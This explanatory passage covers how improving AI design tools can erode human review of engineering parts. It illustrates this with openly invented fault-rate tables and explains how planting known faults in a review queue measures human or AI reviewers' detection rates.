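Better tools produce fewer faults, but reviewers may then stop looking for them. The closest evidence comes from an experiment with 577 people, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), in which 10%, 30% or 50% of an AI's diagrams contained planted errors. People who saw more errors used the AI less. The experiment didn't measure how carefully people checked the diagrams, and even its lowest error rate was high for a tool that engineers would trust to design parts.

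The product can become safer even as the review becomes emptier. These invented figures are for 1,000 brackets:

| Tool and reviewer | Faulty before review | Caught | Released | Reviews per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool, alert reviewer | 100 | 90 | 10 | 11 |
| Better tool, alert reviewer | 10 | 9 | 1 | 111 |
| Better tool, distracted reviewer | 10 | 5 | 5 | 200 |
| Better tool, no reviewer | 10 | 0 | 10 | None caught |

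With the better tool, the distracted reviewer lets through half as many faulty brackets as the alert reviewer does with the older tool. Even without review, the better tool results in no more faulty brackets than the older tool did with the alert reviewer. A firm that wants to avoid cracked brackets should therefore prefer the better tool, although its reviewer would then stop five faults instead of 90.

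That conclusion depends on the firm making the same number of brackets and on the remaining faults being no more dangerous. If easier generation leads the firm to release three times as many designs, the distracted reviewer lets through 15 faulty brackets instead of five. The faults may also become more dangerous on average, because a better tool could eliminate thin necks and lumpy surfaces but still fail to account for a load that nobody entered.

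The review also becomes expensive. At $450 per check, the price used in the earlier liability calculation, each fault caught costs $5,000 with the alert reviewer using the older tool and $90,000 with the distracted one. That may still be worth paying if a broken bracket could kill someone. For a bracket that holds a cable clip, the firm would do better to review a sample and spend the savings on checking set-ups.

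### Planting faults in the queue

A firm can't work out its reviewers' detection rate from ordinary records, because it doesn't know about the faults they missed. In a planted-fault test, the firm adds designs with known faults to the normal queue without telling the reviewer which they are, and counts how many the reviewer rejects. For the truck bracket, one planted design might have an arm that is too thin, another might leave no room for a spanner, and another might have a set-up that omits braking.

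A few planted faults give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 80% of them, the plausible range for the true detection rate (at the usual 95% confidence level) is:

| Planted faults | Caught | Plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

A firm can tell from ten planted faults whether a reviewer catches almost nothing, but not whether the reviewer is fair or excellent. A useful estimate of how often a reviewer catches one kind of fault takes about 50 to 100. To support a claim that a reviewer catches at least 90%, the reviewer would have to catch 29 in a row, since someone with a true rate of 90% would do that only about 5% of the time. At two planted faults a week, it takes about six months to get through 50. A small firm could pool its reviewers' results to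 reach that number sooner, though the average might hide a reviewer who misses nearly everything.

The firm should estimate the catch rate separately for each kind of fault that matters. A reviewer who catches 48 of 50 thin necks but only two of 50 missing loads has an overall rate of 50%, which is far from the rate for either fault. The firm also needs to count the sound designs the reviewer rejects.

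Planted faults have to resemble the ones the tool makes. If every test bracket has an arm that is obviously too thin, reviewers will soon recognise the tests. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also look harder than usual, so the result applies only while the firm keeps testing. Continued testing can help keep reviewers attentive, because it gives them faults to find when real ones are rare.

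Feedback may help too. Research on AI-assisted decisions outside design found that people's confidence in themselves drifts towards the confidence an AI expresses, and *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that telling people immediately whether they were right reduced the drift. But Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that designers tend to draw flawed conclusions about both the AI and themselves from feedback. A reviewer who misses the braking load should therefore learn not only that the answer was wrong, but also which load was missing and how to find it.

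The same method works for software reviewers. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can find the wrong step in worked problems about forces without being given the answer. A firm that wants an AI to review its brackets could give it the same planted designs as its engineers and compare which faults each misses. With either kind of reviewer, someone other than the reviewer has to keep a list of the planted brackets and block their release, or a bracket whose fault was missed could end up on a truck.
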